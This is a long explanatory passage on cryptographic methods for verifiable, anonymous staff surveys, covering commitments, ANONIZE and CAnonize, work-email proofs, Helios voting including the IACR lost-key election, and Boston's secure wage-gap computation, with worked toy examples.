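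| The root | 60b2, e945 | 2f7a |

The surveyor publishes the root, 2f7a. Suppose the auditor then draws record 3. The surveyor hands over the answer "yes", the salt 9921 and two other codes, 17fb and 60b2. The auditor hashes the answer with its salt to get c3d8, hashes that with 17fb to get e945, and hashes 60b2 with e945 to get 2f7a. This matches the published root, so record 3 has not changed since publication.

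If the surveyor had changed the answer to "no", the first code would be different. That would change the next code and then the root, and the auditor would notice.

The salts prevent the auditor from learning anything about the other three answers. Opening record 3 means showing the auditor the code for record 4, and the auditor could recognise that code if it were a plain hash of "yes".

Checking a record in a larger tree takes few extra codes. The auditor needs at most seven codes besides the record itself to check one of 120 records, and would need at most 20 to check one of a million.

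In a staff survey, the surveyor has to commit to each respondent's name as well as the answer. Otherwise the surveyor could wait until the auditor had drawn a record and then attach the name of a friendly employee who would confirm it. If the surveyor hashes names and answers separately, each with its own salt, they can reveal all 120 answers but only the 47 names that the auditor needs for the calls. The auditor can then count the 78 yeses instead of relying on a rough estimate from the 47 sampled answers.

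### What a commitment leaves open

If Piveteau had published a hash of the customs file as a commitment when he first received it, the reviewer could have seen immediately that CASD's copy was different. The hash would not have explained the difference or shown which copy was more accurate.

A commitment doesn't make an invented answer true either. LaCour could have put his data file into a Merkle tree on the day he finished it, and every record he opened later would have matched the root. Vilhuber lists similar limits for the proposed TRACE standard, which uses hashes and digital signatures to record how an organisation produced a result. The hashes and signatures can reveal an unauthorised change to a file, but they can't confirm that the files are complete or the analysis is correct.

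In a confidential audit, the evidence that the answers are genuine comes from the calls, not from people looking up their own codes, as they can in voting systems such as Helios. Because the root is published before the draw, the auditor can extend the result of the 47 calls to the 73 people nobody called.

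## ANONIZE: proving the right to answer once without giving a name

A telephone audit requires a file that links names to answers. *ANONIZE* (Hohenberger, Myers and colleagues, 2014) describes a survey system that doesn't. Only people on a roster can answer, and only once each, but the organisers can't tell who gave which answer even if they try. As long as the roster is genuine, the system can check eligibility and uniqueness, which normally requires names.

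The researchers' main example was course evaluations. Students usually log in with their university ID to rate a course, and have to trust the university not to look up who wrote what. Even an honest system can leak this information. At the University of Virginia, someone could use records of who had already completed a review to work out the order in which students took part, then compare it with the order of the comments.

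### Registration, roster and answer

ANONIZE needs a *registrar*, who confirms each person's identity once, and a surveyor, who can then run any number of surveys. One organisation could do both jobs.

When an employee registers, her phone or laptop picks a long random number, her secret, and never reveals it. The device sends the registrar a commitment to the secret. The registrar confirms who she is, checks that she has not registered before, and signs her work email address together with the commitment. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. The registrar's signature serves as her anonymous credential for all later surveys.

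To open a survey, the surveyor chooses an identifier for it and publishes the roster, with a signature beside each address that ties the address to that survey. The people listed don't need to do anything at this stage and may not have registered yet.

When the employee answers, her device computes a *one-time tag* from her secret and the survey's identifier. It sends the surveyor the answer, the tag and a zero-knowledge proof of three facts:

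- The registrar signed an address together with a secret that she knows.
- The surveyor signed the same address for this survey.
- The tag comes from the same secret.

The surveyor checks the proof and compares the tag with those already received. A second answer from the same person has the same tag, so the surveyor can reject it or let it replace the first. When the survey closes, the surveyor can publish every answer with its tag and proof. Each respondent can then look for her own answer, and anyone can check every proof.

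### Five staff, one of whom answers twice

*CAnonize* (Lonfils, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster successor to ANONIZE, with a tag formula simple enough to try by hand. The software turns the survey's identifier into a number, *h*. It raises *h* to the power of the employee's secret, divides by a fixed prime number and keeps the remainder as the tag. Real systems do the equivalent with points on a curve and secrets of up to 77 digits, but this example uses 107 as the prime. Suppose *h* is 3 for a survey about delaying the next model and 4 for a later survey about pay.

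| Employee | Secret | Tag in the delay survey | Tag in the pay survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 29 | 61 |
| Ben | 7 | 47 | 13 |
| Chloe | 8 | 34 | 52 |
| Dev | 11 | 62 | 11 |
| Eva | 12 | 79 | 44 |

Ben's tag in the delay survey is 47 because 3⁷ is 2,187, which is 20 × 107 with 47 left over. Suppose that Eva doesn't answer and Ben answers twice. The surveyor sees this:

| Order of arrival | Tag | Answer | Result |
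|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | No | Accepted |
| 2 | 47 | Yes | Accepted |
| 3 | 29 | Yes | Accepted |
| 4 | 47 | Yes | Rejected as a repeat |
| 5 | 62 | No | Accepted |

The result is two yeses out of four, whereas without the tags it would have been three out of five. The surveyor knows that one person sent both the second and fourth answers, but can't tell that it was Ben. Lonfils and colleagues confirm that a repeated answer reveals nothing else in either system.

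Ben can't get a different tag by making up a new secret, because the registrar signed a commitment to 7. He can't register the same address again, and he can't use Eva's place on the roster without her credential. But if he claimed to have lost his phone and the registrar let him start again with a new secret, he would have a new tag and could answer again. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) describes a similar gap in another system, where people can answer twice if the keys change during a survey, and recommends that surveys end before the keys change. Similarly, a registrar could refuse to replace credentials while a survey is open.

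Ben's tags in the two surveys look unrelated, so nobody can use them to link his answers. But if a surveyor gives both surveys the same identifier, his tag will be the same in both. A dishonest surveyor could ask staff about their job and office in one survey, then reuse its identifier for the survey about delays. The job details might then reveal which answers about delays are Ben's. ANONIZE prevents this by requiring the respondent's software to stop if it has already taken part under that identifier, which works as long as the device keeps a record of the identifiers it has used.

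### How a proof hides the secret

Here is how Ben could prove that he knows the secret behind tag 47 without revealing it:

1. He picks a random number, say 3, and sends 3³, which is 27.
2. He receives a random challenge, say 2.
3. He multiplies the challenge by his secret, adds his random number and sends the result: 2 × 7 + 3 = 17.
4. The surveyor divides 3¹⁷ by 107 and then divides 27 × 47² by 107. Both leave a remainder of 44, so the proof passes.

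The surveyor can't work out the secret from 17 without knowing the random number Ben added. With numbers this small, the surveyor could find the secret by trying every possibility, but no computer could do that with the large numbers used in practice. Someone who didn't know the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge before step 1.

In ANONIZE, Ben's device computes the challenge itself by hashing the number from step 1 together with the survey's identifier and his answer, so he can't choose a convenient challenge. If anybody changed his yes to a no in transit, the challenge would change and the proof would fail. The full proof applies similar checks to the two signatures. The same number represents Ben's address in both, so he can't combine his own credential with Eva's entry on the roster.

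Two older tools solve part of this problem. With a *blind signature*, the registrar signs a token without seeing it, and the employee later submits the token with her answer. She needs a new token for every survey, and if she uses it too soon, the timing may identify her. A *ring signature* lets her sign on behalf of a group and requires only public keys from the other members, but in the basic version nobody can tell if she signs twice.

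Ring signatures are attractive because the other group members don't have to cooperate or even know they are included. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*, a forum post, considers them for whistleblowers and notes that "linked" versions can detect repeat signers. But the employees need public keys that others can connect to their names, and the author doesn't expect many Anthropic or OpenAI staff to create such keys.

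*PrePaMS* (2024) adds to ANONIZE's design. It lets organisers reward participants and decide who can join a study based on which earlier studies they took part in, without identifying anyone. A staff survey could use this to put a follow-up question only to people who answered the first round.

### Speed and assumptions

In the faster of ANONIZE's two settings, preparing an answer took about 0.09 seconds on a 2009 iMac, and checking one took 0.12 seconds. At that speed, checking the 120 answers in the running example would take about 15 seconds, and checking a million would take 33 hours on one processor core. The security proof rests on standard assumptions only in the slower setting, where each check takes about 2.2 seconds and checking 120 answers takes about four and a half minutes.

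The browser company Brave used ANONIZE in its system for paying content creators, and some universities used it for class surveys. Brave later switched to other tools, partly because of the computation required and partly because it needed different features. Lonfils and colleagues found that one person's registration, addition to the roster and answer together took 179 milliseconds on a modern laptop with CAnonize and 440 with their own version of ANONIZE. Either is fast enough for a survey of 400 staff.

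The privacy guarantee holds even against an attacker who controls both the registrar and the surveyor, picks two employees and two answers, and knows what both employees said in every other survey. This attacker can't do noticeably better than a coin toss at guessing who gave which answer. The guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard for any computer to solve, and on the hash function behaving like a perfectly random one, which cryptographers often assume but can't prove. ANONIZE relies on several of these mathematical problems, while CAnonize relies on only one, which researchers have studied closely.

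CAnonize has one long-term disadvantage. Its registrar receives a number from which a large enough quantum computer could calculate an employee's secret, and from that her tag in every survey. ANONIZE's commitment would not reveal the secret even to a computer with unlimited power.

The guarantee against false answers is weaker because it depends on the registrar being honest. A corrupt registrar can't find out how Ben answered, but it can register people who don't exist.

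### Who writes the roster?

An employer that writes the roster and also acts as registrar could add 50 invented employees and submit a "no" for each. In the running example, the result would fall from 78 of 120 (65%) to 78 of 170 (46%), and all 170 proofs would be valid.

Publishing the roster helps, because staff can look for names they don't recognise. This might work in a company of 400, but few people would notice 50 strange names among several thousand. The company may also have good reasons not to publish a list of its AI researchers. An auditor could instead check a random sample of the roster against payroll records and meet the people in it. If 50 of 450 names were false, a sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Finding employees the company left out is harder and would probably require a separate source of names, such as a staff association.

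The employer could also learn who registered. If 130 people register the week before a survey about safety, the employer can guess that they intend to answer. ANONIZE's inventors suggest registering students when they enrol, and a company could do the same with new staff, so that the employer could infer nothing about a person's opinions from their having a credential. An outside registrar, such as a university, could keep the list of registered people from the employer. But the registrar would have to confirm that those people work at the company, and if it did so through work email, the employer's mail server would have a record of the emails.

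A published roster can also make the group of possible respondents look larger than it is. ANONIZE lets anyone check who is on the roster, so that a surveyor can't secretly aim a survey at one person. But the roster may include people who have never registered. If it has 400 names and only three have registered, any answer must have come from one of those three. A registrar that knows this can narrow down who answered without breaking any cryptography. Publishing the number of people on the roster who have registered would help, though readers would have to trust that number too.

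The surveyor could also send Ben a roster signed with a different key from everyone else's. His proof would work only with that key, which would identify him. Staff can prevent this by comparing the key they received with the key posted on a public page.

### Work emails and company logins

Some newer tools let staff prove where they work without asking the employer to register anyone. Most large email providers automatically sign outgoing messages using the DKIM standard. The signature covers the sender, the recipient and the text, and anybody can check it with a public key the company posts online. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of ZK Email, a tool that proves facts about a signed message while hiding the rest. An employee could show that a message came from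 an address at her company without revealing the address. The researchers, several of whom work on ZK Email, report that a laptop can make a proof in as little as 3.8 seconds.

Someone who holds a message signed by the company isn't necessarily an employee, since journalists and customers also receive signed email from it. A survey would therefore have to ask for something specific, such as a message containing a code, sent from the employee's work account to her personal one. The employer's server would then have a copy, as it does when organisers check signatories by work email.

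The employer's server can sign any message in the company's name, so an employer could create any number of false employees. The server that receives the message can also use it to produce a proof of employment. If the employee sends the code to her Gmail account, for example, Google could in principle pass as an employee of her company.

Preventing repeat answers is harder with email than with ANONIZE. Software could derive a one-time tag from the message, but the mail server also has the message, so it could compute the tag and link the answer to the employee. Londhe and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity and uniqueness are "in tension" here. A tag based only on her email address would be no better, because an employer could compute it for all 400 staff. ANONIZE avoids the problem because its tag depends on a secret stored only on the employee's device, and the registrar ensures that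 she has only one.

StealthNote, a message board for anonymous posts by members of an organisation, uses logins instead. According to *StealthNote*, a page by Aztec, the blockchain company that hosts the board on its website, an employee signs in with her work Google account. Google returns a signed token containing her name, her email address and a hash of her message. She then publishes a proof that Google signed the token for somebody at her company, without revealing her name or address. In a variant described in *Verified Anonymous SNS*, Ecosyste.ms' entry for a 2025 software project, the token contains the hash of a temporary key.

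The login works only for organisations that use Google's accounts. Google can see that the employee signed in to StealthNote and when, and an employer can often see which outside services its staff sign in to. According to *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*, Aztec verifies the posts and hosts the board, so it could refuse to show some of them. If a survey's host did the same with responses, the results would be incomplete.

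| | ANONIZE | Signed work email | Company login |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a proof shows | A registrar and a surveyor accepted this person | Someone has a message that the company's server signed | Someone could use a company account that day |
| Who could create false staff | The registrar and surveyor together | Whoever controls the mail server | Google, or whoever manages the company's accounts |
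| Former staff | Excluded if the roster is up to date | May still have old messages | Excluded once the company closes the account |
| Contractors | The surveyor decides | Included if they have a company address | Included if they have a company account |
| A person with two accounts | The registrar can refuse the second | Can answer twice | Can answer twice |

A survey could exclude many former employees by asking for a recent message, because a DKIM signature can include the time of signing. Contractors with a company address would still pass this check, as they do when organisers check work email.

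A group such as AIWI, which relies partly on trivia questions to recognise staff, would be much better able to keep out strangers with either tool. But neither would give it a roster, so it still couldn't calculate a response rate or tell whether it had reached a typical group of staff.

These tools also depend on careful programming. Londhe and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found vulnerabilities in zkLogin, a related system for login tokens. If an attacker can add a second field with the same name to a token, the software may read the wrong one. They say ZK Email's strict format checks prevent this attack. A survey organiser would still want an independent review of the code, because a single mistake could let any number of impostors submit valid-looking proofs.

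### Traces, small groups and borrowed credentials

These proofs don't hide the network address an answer comes from or the time it arrives. The ANONIZE paper recommends using a proxy, which passes the answer on from a different address, or Tor, a network that sends it through several computers to hide its origin. Using Tor at the office might itself attract attention. Timing can still identify someone if she registers at 14:30 and an answer arrives at 14:32. Long gaps between registration and the survey help, and the surveyor can shuffle the answers before publishing them.

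The size of the group limits how well a proof of membership protects people. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* includes a signed message that must have come from either the paper's author or the whistleblower Edward Snowden, and remarks that readers will easily guess which. If a roster has five people, a colleague who knows everyone's views could probably guess who gave which answer.

Employees can also lend or sell their credentials. If a campaigner persuaded 30 of the 280 people who didn't answer to hand over theirs, and used them all to say yes, the result would rise from 65% to 72% (108 of 150), and every check would still succeed. Letting people replace their answers would make buying credentials less attractive, because a seller who kept a copy of the secret could change the answer just before the deadline.

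Coercion is more worrying in a survey about the employer. A manager who forces Ben to reveal his secret can compute 3⁷, find tag 47 in the published list and see that Ben said yes. The manager could do the same for every earlier survey that published its tags. Ben could delete the secret right after answering, but then he couldn't find his answer in the list or take part in the next survey.

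## Helios: a tally that respondents and outsiders can check

ANONIZE lets the surveyor read every answer without learning who sent it. Helios, a web-based voting system, can show who sent each ballot, but the ballots stay encrypted and only their total becomes public. Voters can check that their own ballot is on the list of encrypted ballots, and anyone can check that the total matches the list.

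Adida's *Helios* (2008) introduced the voting system for student governments, clubs and online communities. People have since cast about two million votes with it, according to lecture slides from NTUA (2025), a technical university in Athens. Keeler and Smyth's *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) describes why such systems are hard to design. A voting system that is a complete black box keeps votes secret, but nobody can verify its result.

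### From a tick to a public list

Suppose the surveyor in the running example uses Helios to ask about delaying the next model. Before voting opens, the surveyor freezes the roster, the questions and the dates. Every employee receives an email with a password, a link and a hash of these settings, so employees can detect a later change.

Ana opens the link and ticks yes. Her browser encrypts the answer before sending anything, and she can disconnect from the internet during this step. The browser then displays a hash of the encrypted answer, which serves as her receipt. She logs in only after this, to cast the ballot. Helios emails her a copy of the receipt and adds her name and encrypted ballot to a public list, where she can check that the ballot matches her receipt.

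A matching receipt shows that Helios stored the ballot Ana's browser made, but not that the browser encrypted a yes. A corrupt web page could display "yes" and encrypt "no". Helios therefore lets her challenge the ballot instead of casting it. The browser must then reveal the random number it used, and she can repeat the encryption with a separate program to check that "yes" produces the code on her receipt. The browser then encrypts her answer again with a new random number, and she can cast that ballot or challenge it too. Because the browser must show the code before she chooses, a corrupt page risks detection every time it encrypts the wrong answer.

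Because the login comes last, an outside auditor who isn't on the roster can run the same test. The late login also makes it harder for a corrupt server to cheat particular people, although Adida notes that it might still identify someone by network address.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its board with Helios. In one early election, IACR reported, 475 members cast 499 ballots, with only each member's last ballot counted, and submitted another 26 as challenges. If the software had altered a random 5% of ballots, 26 challenges would have had a 74% chance of detecting it. At 1%, the chance would have been only 23%.

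### Adding three answers without opening them

Helios originally shuffled the encrypted ballots and opened them one by one. Since version 2.0, it has been able to add them up while they are still encrypted. IACR's *About the Helios System* explains that the *trustees*, who hold the decryption keys, then open only the combined ballot.

The addition works with remainders, like the tags in ANONIZE. This example uses 23 as the prime, so every result is the remainder after division by 23. Three trustees hold the secret keys 2, 3 and 4. Each publishes 2 raised to the power of their key, which gives 4, 8 and 16. The product of these numbers is 512, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the survey's public key is 6.

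To encrypt an answer, the browser picks a random number and computes a pair of numbers. The left one is 2 raised to the power of the random number. The right one is 6 raised to the same power, then doubled if the answer is yes.

| Respondent | Answer | Random number | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| Ben | No | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Chloe | Yes | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| All three multiplied | | | 12 | 16 |

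For Ana, 6³ is 216, which leaves a remainder of 9, and doubling gives 18. The public list shows only the names and the left and right numbers. Ana and Chloe gave the same answer, but their pairs look unrelated because their random numbers differ.

Anyone can do the multiplication in the last row. Each yes doubles the right-hand product, but the random numbers hide how many doublings there are. To remove the effect of the random numbers, each trustee raises the left-hand product, 12, to the power of their own key. The results are 6, 3 and 13, and multiplying them leaves 4. Dividing 16 by 4 gives 4, which is two doublings, so two people said yes. With 120 respondents, the software would try the 121 possible totals until one matched.

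Real elections use far larger numbers. The prime in the 2008 version had about 308 digits.

### Honest trustees and well-formed ballots

A trustee could falsify the total by publishing a wrong number in the last step, so Helios requires a proof. The trustee with key 3 published 8 before the survey and 3 after it, and has to show that the same key produced both:

1. The trustee picks a random number, say 4, and publishes 2⁴ and 12⁴, which leave 16 and 13.
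2. The challenge is, say, 2.
3. The trustee publishes 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.
4. Observers check that 2¹⁰ and 16 × 8² both leave 12, and that 12¹⁰ and 13 × 3² both leave 2.

As in ANONIZE, a hash supplies the challenge, so anyone can check the proof later without contacting the trustee.

Respondents could also cheat by encrypting something other than a yes or a no. The podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025) gives the example of a ballot worth "minus five votes", which would cancel five real ones. Nobody would notice, because individual ballots are not decrypted. Each ballot therefore needs a zero-knowledge proof that it contains either zero or one.

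A well-formed ballot can still threaten privacy if the system accepts copies. Suppose that Chloe submits a copy of Ana's encrypted ballot as her own. She doesn't know what it says, but Ana's answer now counts twice. If the total is two or three, Ana said yes, and if it is zero or one, she said no. Cortier and Smyth found a flaw in Helios 2.0 that let an attacker break voters' privacy, and exploited it in a mock election (*Attacking and fixing Helios*). Cortier and Kremer presented a fix and a proof of security for the corrected version (*D4.3 Results on a real life case study*, 2012).

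The trustees are a greater danger to privacy, because the keys that open the total also open any single ballot. If all three trustees applied their keys to Ana's left number, 8, they would get 18, 6 and 2, whose product leaves a remainder of 9. Her right number, 18, is twice that, so she said yes. The trustees can't do this if even one of them refuses to take part. The 2008 version had only one trustee, the Helios server, so anyone who broke into it during an election could read every vote.

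### The election that nobody could decrypt

In 2025, IACR held an election for three directors and four officers. IACR (2025) planned voting for 13 October to 14 November, but it ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to The Register's *Cryptology association lost key needed to run its election*. The three members of the election committee served as trustees, and opening the result required all three of their keys.

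Two of the trustees supplied their part of the decryption. The third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key, so nobody could learn the result. In its statement of 21 November 2025, IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and directed members to the public election page. There they could see that the decryption had failed because one trustee's part was missing, but not how he had lost his key.

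IACR voided the election and opened a new one the same day, with the same candidates and membership roll. Voting was to close on 20 December. Yung resigned as trustee and was replaced by Michel Abdalla, whose term as IACR's president was expiring that year. IACR said it would give trustees a written procedure and require only two of the three keys, so that losing one would no longer prevent a count. The following March, a press release by RSAC (2026), a company that runs security conferences, named Allison Bishop as IACR's president. She had been vice president before the election, which suggests that the rerun succeeded.

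Rerunning a staff survey could do more damage, because some employees might be too nervous to answer again after a month of office talk about it, and others might have changed their minds. Even in IACR's rerun, members who had opted out of Helios emails had to opt back in before they could vote.

### How many trustees should it take?

Heise's *WTF* suggests that IACR considered collusion between trustees a much greater risk than locking itself out. Requiring all three keys gives the strongest protection against collusion, but it also gives every trustee a veto. The last trustee can see the result before deciding whether to use their key. In the example, once the others have published 6 and 3, the trustee with key 4 can privately compute 13 and learn that two people said yes. A trustee who disliked the result of a staff survey could then claim to have lost the key.

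With a threshold of two out of three, no single trustee has a veto. The three keys in the example add up to 9, and all three are needed to recover that sum. The trustees could instead make 9 the starting point of a straight line. If the line rises by 5 at each step, it passes through 14, 19 and 24, and each trustee receives one of these values. Any two trustees can work out the slope and follow the line back to 9, but one trustee alone can't, because a line through a single value could start anywhere. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders, and the trustees can combine their results without putting the whole key together.

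The price is that two dishonest trustees can now open individual ballots. Suppose that each trustee has a 2% chance of losing the key and a 2% chance of being willing to collude, and that these risks are independent:

| Keys needed | Chance of losing the result | Chance that enough trustees would collude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

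The 2% is invented, but the pattern holds for any small risk. Requiring two of the three trustees instead of all three makes a lost result about 50 times less likely and collusion about 150 times more likely. Requiring three of five trustees makes both less likely than requiring two of three does, but the surveyor then has to find five suitable people.

The independence of the trustees matters more than these calculations. Three managers at the same developer could all receive the same instruction, so a staff survey would do better to choose trustees from, say, a university, a law firm and a staff association. The surveyor should also test the software in advance. Speakers on the podcast believed that standard Helios did not yet support a threshold such as two of three trustees, although modified versions did.

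### How Helios does on the five checks

Helios is strongest at tabulation. Its verification specification explains where to download the result and its proof, so any programmer can write a checker. Two researchers in Belgium built an independent monitor for an IACR demonstration election. One competent person who runs such a tool and reports the outcome is enough to expose a false total, even if, as the podcast's speakers suspected, few people use these tools.

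Integrity also depends on the voters. Adida acknowledges that a corrupt server could replace somebody's ballot, and relies on voters to notice. A help page for a university's installation of Helios therefore goes too far in telling voters that not even the administrators can alter their vote.

Completeness also depends on respondents looking up their receipts. Suppose the surveyor drops 5 answers and each respondent has a 10% chance of checking. The chance that none of the five affected respondents checks is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that anybody notices is only about 41%. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 45% of respondents to check.

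Larger frauds are much riskier. If the surveyor deleted 36 noes to turn an even split into 65% yes, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 36 people noticed. Dropping 5 noes would only raise the result from 62% to 65%. But these odds hold only if the surveyor can't predict who will check. A surveyor who can predict this would drop the answers of people who never look. The server could also show Ana a list that includes her ballot and give everyone else a list without it. Adida expects auditors to republish the list, so that voters can check an independent copy.

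An employee who finds her ballot missing still has to complain, which means admitting that she took part in the survey. She also has to be believed, because someone could falsely claim that a ballot is missing. Helios, as Adida described it, doesn't sign the encrypted ballot before she casts it. If the surveyor signed a receipt for every ballot it accepted, she could prove to an auditor that hers had disappeared.

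Helios relies on whoever confirms the voters' identities to ensure eligibility and uniqueness. *Exploiting re-voting in the Helios election system* (2016) explains that a third party authenticates the ballots and that the list shows at most one ballot per identity. This is sufficient if the third party is honest, but, as with ANONIZE, it doesn't help if the roster contains invented people. Adida also warns that a corrupt server, which knows everyone's password, could cast ballots in the names of people who haven't voted. In the running example, 280 staff didn't answer. If the server cast ballots for 20 of them and each of those 20 had a 5% chance of looking at the list, the chance that at least one would notice is 64%.

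Non-respondents can catch this only because the list shows names, but the employer can also use the list to see who took part. A staff survey could replace the names with the one-time tags from ANONIZE. Respondents could still look up their own ballots, but non-respondents could no longer check the list for their names.

Anyone can copy the public list and keep it, so the encryption has to last for as long as an answer could harm someone, which nobody can promise. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (November 2026) reported that 21 researchers had formed a group to advise on newly discovered weaknesses, amid speculation that AI would find some.

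### If an employer demands proof

Ana's receipt doesn't reveal her answer unless someone learns the random number used to make it. If her manager learns that the number was 3, he can compute 6³, get 9, and see that the 18 beside her name is twice that. She can't claim she said no, because a no would have produced 9.

Normally she has no such proof, because the browser deletes the random number when she casts her ballot. Challenging a ballot doesn't give her proof either, because she can't cast a ballot she has challenged. But Adida added a button labelled "Coerce Me!" to make it obvious that people can be pressured when they vote online. The button puts her answer and the random number into an email and still lets her cast that ballot. Even without the button, a manager could give her altered software that saves the number, or stand behind her as she votes.

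Letting people vote again offers some protection. Ana could vote as her manager wants and replace the ballot that evening. But if the list shows her name, he can see that the ballot beside it has changed.

Adida recommends Helios only where coercion isn't a serious concern, and a survey about one's employer may not meet that condition. A developer that demanded proof of how all 400 staff answered would probably be found out. Quiet pressure on a team of six is more plausible, and Helios would do little to prevent it.

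### Questions that can be added up

Encrypted addition works for any question with a fixed set of answers. For a question with five options, the browser encrypts a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, and proves that exactly one of the five values is a 1. IACR's demonstration election had six questions, some with two options, some with many, and one that let voters mark all that applied. The totals for a rating question are enough to calculate the mean and median.

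The totals aren't enough for a cross-tabulation, a table that breaks down one answer by another. If 78 people want a delay and 60 fear retaliation, the totals don't show how many do both. To find out, the surveyor would have to offer each combination as a separate option in advance. Two yes/no questions need only four options, but splitting a yes/no answer by ten teams, four grades and three offices needs 240, twice the number of respondents, so many of the totals would be small cells.

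The surveyor also can't remove respondents who contradict themselves, as AIWI does, or phone people whose answers look odd, as Anthropic did. This prevents some legitimate corrections, but it also stops anyone from picking out unwelcome answers to delete or query.

Free-text answers can't be summed, but the original version of Helios can handle them because it shuffles the ballots to separate them from the names and then opens each one. The server puts the encrypted ballots in a new order and encrypts them again so that nobody can match them with the originals. To prove that it hasn't replaced any ballots, it makes a second shuffle. A random challenge then determines whether it must reveal the second shuffle or the difference between the two. A server that has cheated can prepare for one of these demands but not both. Helios repeats the test 80 times, so a cheating server has less than one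 chance in 10²³ of passing. In 2008, producing this proof for 500 voters and two questions took about three hours on a cheap server.

After a shuffle, everyone can read every comment, so respondents would still have to be careful what they write. Adida shuffled each question separately so that nobody could recognise a voter by an unusual combination of answers. This again rules out cross-tabulations.

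## The Boston wage-gap study: totals computed without anyone seeing the inputs

Helios publishes every ballot in encrypted form and relies on trustees to decrypt only the total. Since 2015, employers in Greater Boston have used a simpler method to add up what they pay men and women. They learn the combined result without showing their payrolls to one another or to the organisers.

The study is a project of the Boston Women's Workforce Council (BWWC), which the city's mayor created in 2014. BWWC wanted to measure pay gaps from employers' own records, which are more detailed than what people tell the census. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project stalled even though many employers had pledged to take part. Employers feared legal and commercial trouble if their payroll data leaked, and the outside bodies that might have held the data feared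 lawsuits. Researchers at Boston University then proposed secure computation, so that no outside body would have to hold the data.

### Ten years of results

About 40 employers took part in the first collection, in 2015. The later rounds were larger:

| Round | Employers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,705 |
| 2019 | 123 | 140,000 |
| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 |
| 2025 | 101 | 125,000 |

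Most of these counts come from the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. The first published result was that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. The City of Boston gave the averages as $78,954 for women and $103,155 for men. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues' *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* reports that, for 2017, white women earned 75 cents for every dollar a white man earned, Asian women 71 cents, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49.

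The gender wage gap fell from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Over the same period, the gap between white employees and employees of colour grew from 27 to 31 cents.

The drop from 21 to 12 cents is hard to interpret. Men's pay fell considerably while women's stayed fairly stable, and the researchers say they can't tell why from their data. Participation is voluntary, so the group of employers changes from round to round. If a bank with many highly paid men dropped out, men's average pay would fall even if nobody's salary had changed. An analyst with each employer's figures could compare only the employers that took part both times, but the combined totals don't allow this.

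### Adding payrolls in pieces

Suppose three employers want to know the combined pay of their female managers. Their figures, in thousands of dollars, are 120, 310 and 245. Each employer splits its figure into three pieces and sends one to a university, one to a law firm and one to an accountancy firm.

The arithmetic works like a clock that returns to 0 after 999, so only the last three digits of a sum count. The first employer picks two pieces at random, 417 and 856. They add up to 1,273, which is 273 on this clock. The third piece has to bring the sum round to 120, so it is 847. The other two employers do the same:

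| | True figure | University | Law firm | Accountants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 120 | 417 | 856 | 847 |
| Employer 2 | 310 | 905 | 233 | 172 |
| Employer 3 | 245 | 68 | 591 | 586 |
| Sum on the clock | 675 | 390 | 680 | 605 |

Each of the three bodies adds up its own column and publishes the sum. The sums add up to 1,675, which is 675 on the clock, the correct total. The total must stay below 1,000 or it would wrap round too, so real systems use much larger numbers.

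If the university and the law firm combine their pieces of employer 1's figure, they get 273. The true figure could still be anything from 0 to 999, depending on the third piece, so they have learned nothing about it. All three bodies would have to collude to recover it.

The employers themselves can learn more, because they know the total. If employers 2 and 3 tell each other their figures, they can subtract their combined 555 from the total of 675 and find that employer 1 pays 120. Secret sharing can't prevent this. Adding employers makes it harder, and Boston's software required at least five to produce a result.

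The Boston study splits each figure into two pieces instead of three. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes the steps. Each employer's browser adds a random number, called a mask, to the true figure and sends the masked figure to the university. It also sends the mask, encrypted so that only BWWC can read it. The university adds up the masked figures, and BWWC adds up the masks and subtracts their total from the university's.

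With masks of 640, 855 and 92, the three employers would send the university 760, 165 and 337. On the clock, these numbers add up to 262 and the masks to 587. Subtracting 587 from 262 gives −325, which is 675 on the clock. The real software repeats this for every cell of a spreadsheet that breaks pay down by gender, ethnicity and type of job.

### Who must not collude

The university and BWWC could read every employer's figures by combining what they hold. Himmelsbach and colleagues write that the two would never do so, because both depend on their reputations and would risk legal liability. Those are good reasons to expect honesty, though "never" seems too strong. Some employers insisted that both organisations sign a nondisclosure agreement. The system's designers thought a contract specifically banning collusion, with penalties, would have protected employers better.

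The two organisations also have close ties. In 2026 the university described BWWC as "an organization housed at BU", and one of its sociologists analysed the latest data with BWWC's staff. Nothing suggests that anyone has misused these ties. But a hacker or someone with a court order might obtain both halves of the data more easily if one institution houses both organisations, so employers would want to know whether the two share any computers or administrators.

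The method also assumes that both organisations do the calculation as agreed. Some forms of secure computation can detect a participant that doesn't, but they typically need a list of contributors in advance, and Boston's designers wanted employers to be able to join without being listed beforehand. The software's code is public as *web mpc*, but outsiders can't recompute the total as they can with Helios, so they have to trust that BWWC published the number it calculated.

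### False payrolls and honest mistakes

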